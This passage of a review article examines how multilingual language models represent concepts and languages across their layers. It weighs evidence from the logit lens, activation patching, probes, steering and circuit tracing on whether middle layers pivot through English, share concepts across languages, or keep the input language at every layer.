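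The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model when it translates into Chinese. Entropy measures how evenly the lens spreads probability across tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits.

| Layers | Entropy under the lens | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
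| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

In layers 41 to 70, the lens assigns a high probability to an English word even though the vectors point mostly away from all output words. This is possible because a logit depends on length as well as direction. The rescaled vectors in this model have a length of about 90 and the token vectors about 1.5, so a cosine of only 0.1 gives a logit of about 14. That makes the token roughly a million times as likely as one whose vector is at right angles to the rescaled vector.

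Wendler and colleagues interpret the three blocks of layers as follows. The first assembles tokens into words and larger units of meaning. The second works in a concept space, where a vector represents an idea, such as a flower, along with the context and the language to answer in. English words score highest there because the model trained on so much English text that their output vectors lie closer to the concepts than those of words in other languages. The third block turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information not needed to predict the next token, which would explain why token energy rises.

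This argument shows that the middle layers contain much more than a predicted English word, but it is weak evidence against a pivot. Even in the last layers, where the model is about to output a Chinese word, token energy is only about 30%. A vector can evidently determine the output word even when most of it points in other directions. A model that had translated "fleur" into "flower" would also have to represent the context and the target language, so its token energy would probably be low too.

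### Moving a concept without its language

Since the lens gives only correlational evidence, several members of the same team used activation patching. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) took pairs of translation prompts that differ in both the concept and the languages. For example, one prompt might be for translating "book" from German into Italian with Llama 2 7B, and the other for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs.

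When Dumas and colleagues patched at layers 0 to 11, the model still produced the Chinese word for "lemon". Patching at layers 12 to 16 changed the language but not the concept, and the model produced "limone", the Italian word for "lemon". Patching at later layers changed both, and the model produced "libro", the Italian word for "book". They infer that the model determines the output language before the concept in this task, though they note that a parallel study of factual recall found the opposite order.

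To change the concept without the language, they instead patched the last token of the word to be translated, replacing its vector at some layer and all later ones, and left the end of the prompt alone. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book", provided that the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. The model determines at the end of the prompt that the answer should be in Chinese. Attention seems to carry the concept there from the earlier word, mostly in layers 16 to 20, so a patch that begins after those layers is too late to change the answer.

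Patches that changed only the language worked less well in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B than in Llama 2 7B, which suggests that these three models compute the language and the concept in overlapping layers. The separation of stages into distinct layers in Llama 2 7B may therefore be partly a feature of that model.

### Averaging a concept over five languages

Two explanations could account for these patches. The model might have one concept of a book for all languages, plus a separate record of the language. Or it might have a German concept of a book, a Dutch one and so on, with a separate procedure for translating each into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. If the vector for a word in language $\ell_i$ is the sum of a shared concept $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, then the average over $k$ languages is

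$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging across languages leaves the concept intact and mixes only the language-specific parts. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would be a mixture that the model has no way to translate.

The researchers built five source prompts for each concept, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. They then patched the average of the model's activations on these prompts into a prompt for French-to-Chinese translation. This gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than a patch from a single prompt did. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from combining languages rather than from reducing noise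 between prompts. Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual, showed the same improvement.

This is good evidence against separate concepts for each language, and weaker evidence against middle layers that hold only English. None of the five source prompts involved translating from or into English, yet the model could still combine their vectors. If each prompt had already led to the same English word, the five vectors should have been nearly identical, and averaging them would have added little. The gain from averaging suggests that the vectors differ between languages and that the model can use what they have in common.

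A defender of the English pivot could reply that the model sometimes picks the wrong English word, and that averaging cancels out the mistakes. Dumas and colleagues offer a similar explanation, comparing the effect to majority voting, but over concepts instead of English words. Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because they designed it to rule out language-specific concepts rather than an English pivot.

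In a further test, the team patched averaged vectors into a prompt for a definition instead of a translation. A separate model scored how close the resulting definitions were in meaning to dictionary definitions. They were about as good as those the tested model wrote when given the word itself, and sometimes better, so the averaged vectors contain more than a cue for one output word. However, all these experiments used simple nouns that are easy to picture, and the main patching test covered only about 40 of them on each side. The team did not examine concepts that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

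### Sentences with the same meaning

Single nouns are the easiest case for shared concepts, since "book" and "libro" mean almost the same thing. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked at ordinary sentences in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They took the name from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain combines information from sight, hearing and other senses. Their hypothesis covers code, images and sound as well as language. For languages, it predicts that a sentence and its translation will have more similar vectors in the middle layers than two unrelated sentences will.

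They tested this with 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences from professional translators. For each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the two sentences of a pair and subtracted the average for mismatched sentences, because the vectors in a layer can all resemble one another whatever the text. Translations were more similar than mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for the English-dominant Llama 2 and Llama 3, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

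Wu and colleagues then applied the logit lens to Llama 3 as it processed 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. From layer 17 until layer 31, the vectors were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. Wendler and colleagues' finding therefore extends beyond prompts with a fixed template. In Baichuan-2, by contrast, Chinese was prominent in the middle layers even for English text.

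In BLOOM's middle layers, the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, and no language clearly dominated. Zhao and colleagues had counted mostly English tokens in the middle layers of BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM. Either the fine-tuning or the counting method could explain the difference. But BLOOM's middle layers represent translations similarly even though the lens shows no clearly dominant language there, which is hard to explain if a shared space requires a pivot language.

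To check that models use the shared space, Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3's output in one language with words from another. They subtracted the middle-layer vector for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the result near the start of a Spanish or Chinese text for the model to continue. This shifted the sentiment of the continuation about as effectively as a vector built from "Bueno" and "Malo" or from their Chinese equivalents. The English vector also did little harm to the text. In one of the two steering directions, Spanish words raised the perplexity (a measure of disfluency) of Spanish continuations from 7.4 to 10.5, while English words raised it only to 8.8, although these figures varied considerably between runs.

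The experiment shows that English vectors can influence how the model processes other languages, which would be difficult if each language had a separate space. But it would also have worked if the model had been translating the Spanish into English, since an English steering vector would then act on English text.

### Tracing an antonym through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic looked for shared concepts in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by approximating its computations with features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They then traced which features activate which others between the prompt and the output. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active in each language, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). These features together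 activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

The full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic also published in 2025, tested this account by swapping features. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a word similar to "small" instead of "large". When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave a word for "cold". Replacing the features for the language of the prompt changed the language of the answer. The researchers could therefore change the operation, the word it applies to or the language while keeping the other two the same. Some swaps required setting features to about four times their normal strength, which may have pushed the model outside its usual range.

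English has a special status in this circuit, although the other languages do not have to pass through English. The features for largeness connect more directly to the English output word "large", while other languages rely more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language. English is thus closer to a default output, which the model overrides when the prompt is in French or Chinese. This provides a concrete mechanism for a bias like the one Wendler and colleagues proposed. It would also explain why the lens, which skips the later layers, produces English words.

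Anthropic also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. If that trend continues, studies of 7-billion-parameter models may understate the amount of sharing in larger models. However, the evidence from the circuits is narrow because it comes from simple prompts with one-word answers. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools.

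*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a similar method on models trained with different proportions of English. It also found that equivalent questions in different languages use consistent circuits. Intervening on a small set of features in the final layers could change the output language. The paper still describes those features as decoding from a "pivot language", so not everyone who finds shared circuits has given up that idea.

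### Translation without language pairs

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, asked whether the same shared space explains how models translate whole sentences. An interlingua is an intermediate representation that belongs to no particular language. If a model encodes the source sentence into an interlingua and decodes the target sentence from it, the model must be able to encode and decode each language, but it needs no separate machinery for each language pair. The researchers derived three predictions from this hypothesis.

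The first is that skill in each language separately should predict how well a model translates between them. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B tests in 18 languages and fitted the quality of translation from language $S$ to language $T$ as

$$t_{ST} = \beta_S l_S + \beta_T l_T + \beta_0$$

where $l_S$ and $l_T$ are the test scores. Translation quality is a BLEU score, which measures the overlap with a reference translation. Scores on GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, explained 74% of the variation in BLEU for Llama and 51% for Aya. When the team added a term for the product of the two scores, the share explained hardly changed.

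The product term is a poor test for machinery specific to a pair of languages because it depends only on how good the model is at each language. It could not detect that a model translates unusually well between, say, Spanish and Portuguese. In a more informative analysis, the team fitted one number for each source language and one for each target language, with no term for pairs. This explained 93% of the variation for Llama and 88% for Aya, leaving at most 7% and 12% for effects of particular pairs.

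It is less clear whether those numbers measure skill in one language. Perplexity, the most direct measure of how well a model predicts text in a language, explained less than 5% of the variation for either model, though it is hard to compare between languages because their text is tokenised differently. One reason knowledge scores explain more of the variation may be that languages with a lot of training text also tend to have more translated text in the training data.

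The second prediction is that translation and tasks in a single language should use some of the same components. Brinton and colleagues looked for the attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) that matter most for translation. They took a correct translation $r$ and compared its probability after the matching source sentence with its probability after a different one:

$$M = \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{orig}}) - \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{cf}})$$

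Here $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the prompt with the matching sentence, and $p_{\text{cf}}$ is the prompt with the mismatched one. They then estimated how much $M$ would change if each head's activation came from the mismatched prompt instead. Mostly the same heads ranked highest across 56 combinations of eight languages, and some were among the top 20 in every combination. In Llama, the heads most specific to translation were in layers 13 and 14 of 32.

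The team next replaced the outputs of the ten most helpful heads for each target language with their average values. Translation got worse in all eight languages, by about twice as much as when the team did the same to random heads in the same layers. The model also got worse at telling right from wrong answers on GlobalMMLU, again by more than with random heads. The effect on a grammar test was smaller. This suggests that translation and other tasks rely on only partly the same heads.

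The third prediction is that a model can learn to translate a language better from text in that language alone. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and TinyAya-3B on 100 million tokens of either Xhosa sentences matched with their English translations or unmatched text that was 80% Xhosa. Llama's BLEU score for Xhosa-to-English translation rose from 16.8 to 24.8 with unmatched text and to 24.9 with matched sentences. TinyAya's score rose from 23.5 to 26.6 with unmatched text and to 27.8 with matched sentences. Unmatched text produced 99% of the gain from matched sentences in Llama and 73% in TinyAya.

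This is the most practically useful of the three results, especially for languages with few translations to learn from. According to the paper, however, both models had already learned to connect languages during pretraining, possibly from translated text. The main figures are also for translation into English, which requires the model to read Xhosa but not to write it. In other directions, and for German and Thai, unmatched and matched text performed about equally well, with smaller changes for languages the model already handled well.

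Together, the three tests make it unlikely that models rely mainly on separate machinery for each pair of languages, but they do not show that the intermediate representation is independent of English. A system that translated everything into English and then into the target language would also need no machinery for particular pairs, would reuse the same components across languages, and would improve at translating Xhosa once it learned to read Xhosa better.

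### Telling a concept from an English word

Most of the evidence above is consistent with both a shared concept space and a model that converts its input into English. This includes the English words seen under the lens, successful patches between languages and cross-language steering. Distinguishing the two views requires cases in which the English word does not match the concept exactly.

English words with two meanings, such as "spring", provide one such case. French uses "ressort" for the metal spring and "printemps" for the season, and German uses "Feder" and "Frühling". A model translating from French to German should sometimes confuse the two meanings if its middle layers pass on only the English word, but not if they pass on a concept. Comparing ordinary translations would not be enough to test this, because later layers can use attention to get information directly from the French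 word. Dumas and colleagues' method avoids this problem, since a researcher can patch the vector for "ressort" into a prompt that does not contain the word. Distinctions that English lacks, such as the one between the French "tu" and "vous", would also provide test cases.

A variant of amnesic probing could also help. A researcher could delete the direction of the output vector for "flower" from the middle layers and see whether the model still produces "花". If the model did, the English word would probably be a by-product of the concept. If it didn't, the result would be less conclusive, because the deletion might have damaged the concept too.

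None of the experiments described here applies either test, but results from BLOOM and Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to settling the question. In BLOOM, the representations of translations converge without a visible pivot language, though this is weak evidence about models trained mostly on English. In Haiku, the traced path leads from features shared by several languages to a word in the output language, and does not require an English word in between. This is direct evidence against literal translation, but only for a few simple prompts. For Llama 2, the source of most of the original evidence, a shared concept space explains the averaging result more naturally than an English pivot does, but the result does not rule out a pivot.

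The two views are also harder to separate if the pivot can be more than a word. A model's vector for the English "spring" in a sentence about mattresses already includes which kind of spring is meant, so a pivot made of such vectors would pass the "ressort" test. Wendler and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that English could still be a pivot in a semantic sense, though not in a purely lexical one.

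## The view that language is present at every layer

A third view is that every layer represents the input language, and that layers differ only in how strongly they express it. A Swahili problem about tennis balls would therefore stay recognisable as Swahili from the first layer to the last. In the two views described so far, the middle layers use English or shared concepts instead of the input language. The third view also allows for shared concepts in the middle layers, but not for a stage that is free of language.

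### Portuguese, Spanish and French in a small Llama model

The most direct case for this view comes from Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* They studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Their main material was 400,000 sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At every layer, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence to get one vector $h$. The average of these over all sentences in language $\ell$ is that language's centroid, $\mu_\ell$. They then measured how far each sentence lay from the three centroids:

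$$d(h, \mu_\ell) = 1 - \frac{h \cdot \mu_\ell}{\|h\|\,\|\mu_\ell\|}$$

The three versions of a sentence have the same meaning, so a layer without language information should place them at about the same distance from any centroid. Instead, nearly every sentence was closest to the centroid of its own language. The last column of the table comes from a separate test described below.

| Layer | Portuguese nearest own centroid | Spanish | French | Language identification, over 200 languages (macro F1) |
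|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 97.6% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.90 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 0.88 |
| 12 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.88 |
| 16 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

The clusters overlapped somewhat more at layer 8 than at layer 16, but the lowest percentages were at layer 2, not in the middle layers. Transcripts of TED talks gave similar results. Their lowest percentage was 92.1%, for French at layer 3, and all three languages were above 96% at layer 8.

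Martins and Dunn conclude that language organises the vectors at every layer more than content does. Their test can't show this because it doesn't compare the two. Averaging 400,000 sentences removes almost everything particular to any one of them, so the centroids differ in language but hardly in content. A fairer test would measure whether a Portuguese sentence lies closer to its Spanish translation or to an unrelated Portuguese sentence.

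### Sentences that could be in either language

Some sentences are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (This document will be published this week). Martins and Dunn collected 70 of these, had native speakers check them, and measured their distances to the Europarl centroids. They report that the model represents these sentences as closer to Spanish, at least after the earliest layers.

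The full results are less regular. At layer 1, 85% of the ambiguous sentences were nearest the Portuguese centroid, and at layer 4, 83% were nearest the Spanish one. At layer 8, 77% were nearest Portuguese again, but Spanish was the most common nearest centroid from layer 9 to layer 14. At layer 15, every sentence was nearest the French centroid, including those that an added opening sentence had made clearly Portuguese or Spanish. The centroids came from parliamentary speech and the test sentences from news, so in the last layers the distances may reflect register or length as much as language. The lean towards Spanish is therefore hard to trust, and this suggests that a language's position in one kind of text doesn't reliably match its position in another.

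The priming test is more informative. The researchers put an unambiguous sentence before the ambiguous one and averaged the vectors of only the ambiguous sentence's tokens. These words were identical in every condition, but their vectors still moved towards the language of the context. The shift was largest for French and smallest for Spanish, and larger in the intermediate layers than in the first and last ones.

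Identical input words can't account for this difference, so the model must have brought it in from the context through attention. This matters because a language label in the middle layers could otherwise be just a leftover from the input words. The difference may not reflect language, though, since attention also carries over the topic and wording of the earlier sentence. Martins and Dunn tried to separate these effects by looking at the 100 dimensions that best distinguish the three languages. In several early and intermediate layers, Portuguese and French priming moved those dimensions more than the rest of the vector, but Spanish priming mostly didn't.

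They explain the small Spanish shift by saying that the model already treated the sentences as Spanish. But in the examples they print, the Spanish and French openings both mean "There's no way out", while the Portuguese one is a longer sentence about informing someone yesterday. This difference between the examples could explain some of the gap between Portuguese and Spanish.

### More languages and larger models

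Because three related languages are a small sample, Martins and Dunn also trained a separate logistic regression probe at each layer to identify more than 200 languages, using 5,000 sentences per language. The macro F1 score, which weights all languages equally and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at layer 1, 0.90 at layers 2 to 4, and 0.88 or 0.89 at every later layer. Portuguese and Spanish were slightly easier to identify at layer 9 (0.96 and 0.97) than at layer 1 (0.93 each). Thai scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, probably because no other language in the data uses its script. Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored between 0.74 and 0.77.

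These scores don't fall sharply in the middle layers, as they should if those layers discarded the input language. However, averaging over a whole sentence makes the language easy to detect, because each token's vector keeps some trace of the word it started from, and a few dozen such traces are enough to identify most languages. The staged accounts make their strongest claims about the last position of the prompt, where the model is working out its answer, and an average over all positions is weak evidence about that one. A model with only a billion parameters may also keep languages further apart than large models do, as Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model suggests.

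Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, avoid the averaging problem by using only the vector of a sentence's final token. They trained probes to tell English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German apart at all 268 layers of six models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters. Before the first block of layers, accuracy was close to the 20% expected by chance, perhaps because sentences in most of these languages end with the same full stop. After one block it was between 93% and 99.8%, depending on the model, evidently because the final token's vector now contained information about the language from the words before it.

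The label then remained readable, but less accurately than the 99.8% average given in the paper's introduction. In the results table, the averages range from 85.5% for GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Chinese in GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy averaged 71.6% and was 59.2% at the last layer. So the finding holds beyond one small model and beyond averaged vectors, with exceptions, but for only five languages.

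### Two phases or three

Language identity can be readable at every layer but stronger in some layers than in others. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a 32-language benchmark for methods that control a model's output language, reports layer-by-layer measurements for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The similarity between the average vectors for different languages falls steadily with depth and is lowest in layers 22 to 32. Linear probes identify the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. The Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between languages with the spread within each, peaks in the late layers, where the paper also found most of the language-specific neurons.

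*CLaS-Bench* interprets this as two phases, with language-agnostic features early and language-specific ones later. That account is simpler than the staged one because the model would not first turn an input language such as Swahili into something else. It would only build up gradually towards the output language.

This account looks sound for late layers but not for early ones. Kim and Lee identified all five of their languages with at least 99.5% accuracy after the first block of Llama-3.1-8B, the base version of the same model. Early layers may separate languages less than late ones do, but they aren't language-agnostic in the sense of lacking information about language.

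Measures of shared meaning, by contrast, tend to show three phases. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) compared translations of the same sentence in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The average cosine similarity between translations was 0.59 in the first layer, 0.92 in the middle layer and 0.38 in the last. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Lopo and Habibi's team didn't subtract the similarity of unrelated sentences, so the peak may be partly due to all sentence vectors being closer together in the middle layer. The two profiles are compatible because one measures how far apart the languages are on average and the other measures how close a sentence is to its translation.

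The number of phases also depends on the model. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) fitted a cluster to each language at every layer and calculated how confidently a vector could be assigned to one of these clusters. In OLMo-2, confidence was high at nearly all depths, which fits the view that language is always present. In Apertus-8B, it stayed low until the late layers, as a two-phase account predicts. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, it dropped sharply near the start and recovered through the middle and late layers. This pattern has three phases, but the languages mix much earlier than a problem-solving stage in the middle would suggest.

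A layer can still encode the language when confidence is low, because a trained probe can find a direction that separates clusters even if they overlap heavily. But this evidence doesn't show whether models in general have two phases or three.

### Components that serve one language

Probes show what a layer contains, but finding parts of the network that work for only one language would be stronger evidence for this view. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for such parts in *The Same But Different* by comparing English and Chinese. In their first task, which has the same structure in both languages, the model has to complete "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". In BLOOM-560M, largely the same attention heads were active in English and Chinese. The two activity patterns had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one,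 both in English.

They then chose a task that differs between the languages. English verbs change in the past tense ("walk", "walked"), while Chinese verbs keep the same form. In Qwen2-0.5B, which has 24 layers, the heads that copy the right verb worked in both languages, but a head in layer 19 that promotes past-tense forms was frequently active only in English. Removing the feed-forward blocks of the last few layers cut English accuracy from 97% to 47%, about what guessing between the two forms would achieve. The correct verb ranked first on 25.1% of Chinese prompts before the removal and 24.2% after.

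That is causal evidence that some machinery matters in English but not in Chinese. The Chinese result is a weak control, though, because the model got only a quarter of the Chinese prompts right to begin with. The English machinery is also in roughly the last fifth of the network, where, according to the staged account, the model produces words of the output language. The past-tense head promoted both English past tenses and Chinese verbs with 了, a particle that marks completed actions, so it seems to represent something that both languages can express but that the model needs mainly for English.

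Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, found that sharing in the middle layers is itself uneven. They ran parallel sentences in 31 languages through four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, they calculated how closely each of the $d$ units in a layer tracks its own activity across translations, and averaged the correlations:

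$$\text{ANC}(\ell, \ell') = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \text{corr}\left(f^i_\ell(x),\, f^i_{\ell'}(x')\right)$$

Here $f^i_\ell(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ for sentence $x$ in language $\ell$, and $x'$ is its translation into $\ell'$. Scores were high for pairs of languages with plenty of training data and for pairs from the same family or region. Pairs that included a language with little data scored lower. In a two-dimensional map of the middle layer of Aya Expanse 8B, English and Russian overlapped with Indonesian, and Chinese with French, while some other languages were outside the overlaps.

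Wilie and colleagues therefore describe a shared core surrounded by fragments. This counts against any account in which all languages pass through the same middle stage, but it only partly supports the view that language is present at every layer. A poorly learned language may not align with the others because the model gets the meaning of its sentences wrong, which has little to do with labelling them by language.

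### A readable language and a used one

The main reply to this view is that a vector can carry language and meaning in different directions. Suppose a middle layer had only two dimensions, with meaning on the first and language on the second:

$$\text{mpira} = (3, 1), \quad \text{ball} = (3, -1), \quad \text{kitabu} = (-3, 1), \quad \text{book} = (-3, -1)$$

"Kitabu" is Swahili for "book". A probe that checks the sign of the second number identifies the language every time. The Swahili centroid is $(0, 1)$ and the English one is $(0, -1)$, so all four words are nearest the centroid of their own language, as in the Europarl experiment. But "mpira" is 2 units from its translation, "ball", and 6 from "kitabu". The centroid test therefore classifies every word's language correctly even though the space is organised mainly by meaning.

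Whether the model uses the language depends on the next layer's weights. If that layer multiplies the vector by the weights $(1, 0)$, it gets 3 for both "mpira" and "ball". With the weights $(1, 1)$, it gets 4 and 2, so the language changes the result. The vectors are the same in both cases, so no probe of this layer could distinguish the two cases.

In 2,048 dimensions the centroid test is even easier to pass. If meaning varied about equally in all directions, the meaning part of the vector could be ten times as long as the language part and almost every sentence would still be nearest its own language's centroid. Real vectors are less evenly spread, but scores of 98% or 99% don't require language to be a large part of the vector. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) draws a similar distinction between language-sensitive and language-neutral axes, which can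 coexist in one layer.

Qwen2.5-0.5B behaves somewhat like the example. Lopo and colleagues identified the language of sentences in FLORES-200 with a linear probe and, separately, from each sentence's nearest neighbours. Between the first layer and the middle one, the probe's F1 score fell only from 94.2 to 91.8, while the nearest-neighbour score fell from 83.7 to 55.3. So language was still easy to identify with a probe in the middle layer, but it had much less influence on which sentences lay close together.

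They ran the same tests on LaBSE, a model trained to give translations the same sentence vector. In its last layer, the score from neighbours was 3.9, but a linear probe still reached 70.9. If language is this readable in a model trained to ignore it, then readability is a weak test, and finding it at every layer of a language model is less surprising.

None of this shows that the middle layers ignore the label. Some positions need it because the model has to keep track of which language to answer in, which is consistent with both staged accounts. It is less clear whether the label also affects how the model solves the task. *When Less Language is More* (2025) tested this by removing language-specific information from a model's activations while it reasoned. Performance improved across languages, and the intervention worked best in the middle layers. Reasoning there evidently doesn't depend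 on the removed information. But removing it would have changed nothing if no later layer used it, so the label must have been influencing the computation, apparently for the worse.

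## Which language the middle layers resemble, and how training data changes it

Middle layers can retain information about the input language and still resemble another language, meaning that their vectors best match that other language's output words. In Llama 2, the other language is English. If this is because English makes up a large share of its training data, the middle layers of models trained on a different mix should resemble another language, several languages or none.

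### Three models with different amounts of Japanese

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama 2 with two other models of the same size, 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

| Model | English | Japanese | Training tokens | Vocabulary |
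|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | 2,000 billion | 32,000 |
| Swallow (further training only) | 10% | 90% | 100 billion | 43,176 |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | 300 billion | 96,867 |

The team used the same kinds of translation, repetition and cloze tasks as Wendler and colleagues, with 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. When the answer was a Japanese word, Llama 2 showed English in its middle layers, and Swallow showed both English and Japanese. In LLM-jp's middle layers, Japanese dominated, and English was nearly absent during the repetition and cloze tasks.

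When the answer is Japanese, Japanese may appear in the middle layers because the model settles on its output word early, so French and Chinese answers are a better test. With these, Llama 2 again showed English and almost no Japanese. Swallow showed both, but more English. LLM-jp showed more Japanese when the answer was Chinese and more English when it was French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model relies more on whichever of its main languages is closer to the output language.

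Swallow's translations between French and Chinese were an exception, because Japanese was more probable when the output was French. The team suggests that the training data may have contained French–Chinese word pairs, but says this is hard to verify. Alternatively, the Chinese source word may have raised the probability of Japanese words, since Chinese and Japanese share many characters.

Swallow also shows that a language's overall share of the training data is a poor guide to how visible it is in the middle layers. The 90% in the table refers only to the further training. With Llama 2's original 2,000 billion tokens included, Swallow's training text is about 4% Japanese and about 86% English. Yet Japanese is clearly visible in its middle layers, so recent training seems to have much more influence than its share of the total would suggest. Chinese Llama, another Llama model with further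 training, fits this pattern.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the language of the middle layers affects the content of an answer. They asked each model, in Japanese, in which month the school year starts in Japan. The answer is April, but Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, and April appeared only in later layers. In Swallow, the wrong answer ranked first in just one layer, and in LLM-jp it never did. One question can't show whether this effect is common. If it were, it would be serious, because the middle layers would bring in American facts along with English words. September may also rank highly without a pivot through English, simply because most of the text about school years in Llama 2's training data is about countries where they start in September.

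### Four models writing whole sentences

The models in these tests produced single words, but Schut and colleagues applied the lens to four larger models as each wrote 720 sentences. For each word a model produced, they collected the tokens the lens decoded from the layers and asked GPT-4o whether they included an English equivalent. If so, they counted the word as routed through English. The table shows the results for Mandarin and how many of the Mandarin words in their test list are a single token in each model.

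| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin among them | Mandarin words routed through English | Test words that are one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | no | 71% | 50 of 64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | no | 69% | 0 of 64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | no | 55% | 35 of 64 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | yes | 41% | 47 of 64 |

The more languages a model trained on, the less it routed through English. Across French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, Mixtral routed an average of 68% of words through English, and Llama routed 55%. The number of training languages doesn't explain all of this gap, because French and German are main training languages for both models. Mixtral routed 63% of its French words and 71% of its German words through English, compared with 57% and 58% for Llama. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may route more through English because they have less room for separate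 representations. Aya is a counterexample because it has half as many parameters as Llama but routed the least.

Whether a word went through English also depended on its type. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, English equivalents preceded "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not "du" or "le". Nouns and verbs often went through English, but prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Aya and Llama. Schut and colleagues infer that models choose words in a space close to English when those words carry most of the meaning, and handle the others in the language of the prompt. If so, a single sequence of stages can't describe how a model produces every word in a sentence.

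Part of this difference could come from grammar. The choice between "le" and "la" depends on the gender of the French noun, so the English "the" would help little with it. "Du" means "of the" and has no one-word English equivalent for GPT-4o to find. But grammar can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch "en" means "and", and in one of the paper's examples the model produced "en" without "and" appearing first.

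The percentages are probably too high. GPT-4o counted close synonyms and parts of phrases as matches, such as "turned" for the Dutch "bleek" (turned out). For a model with 80 layers, like Llama-3.1-70B, it could compare each word with dozens of tokens, so some matches will be accidental. The researchers checked 100 judgements by hand, which shows whether GPT-4o followed the criteria but not how often matches occur by chance. Comparing each word with the tokens decoded from an unrelated sentence would give an estimate of that rate.

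### Several languages at once

Aya is a natural model to check for several languages in the middle layers because its developers aimed for a balanced training mix. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compared Aya-23-8B with Llama 3.1-8B on 54 translation tasks covering 13 languages. For each language, the researchers added up the lens probability of the correct word and its synonyms across the layers. These totals differed significantly between the two models in 8 of the 13 languages.

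When Aya translated from English into Chinese, words from several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama showed mostly English until the final layers. In Aya, English was still significantly stronger than the other languages, so balanced training seems to have reduced its lead without removing it. English was also the source language here, so some of the English may be left over from the prompt.

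The output language affected the readings more than the input language did. Its presence in the task significantly changed the probabilities of 12 languages, compared with 7 for the input language. Even in a single model, then, the language that the middle layers resemble depends on the task.

### Qwen and BLOOM

Qwen is a family of Chinese models trained on a lot of both English and Chinese. *Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports finding no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, but in Mistral-7B, English words appeared before the model answered in Chinese, Japanese or Russian.

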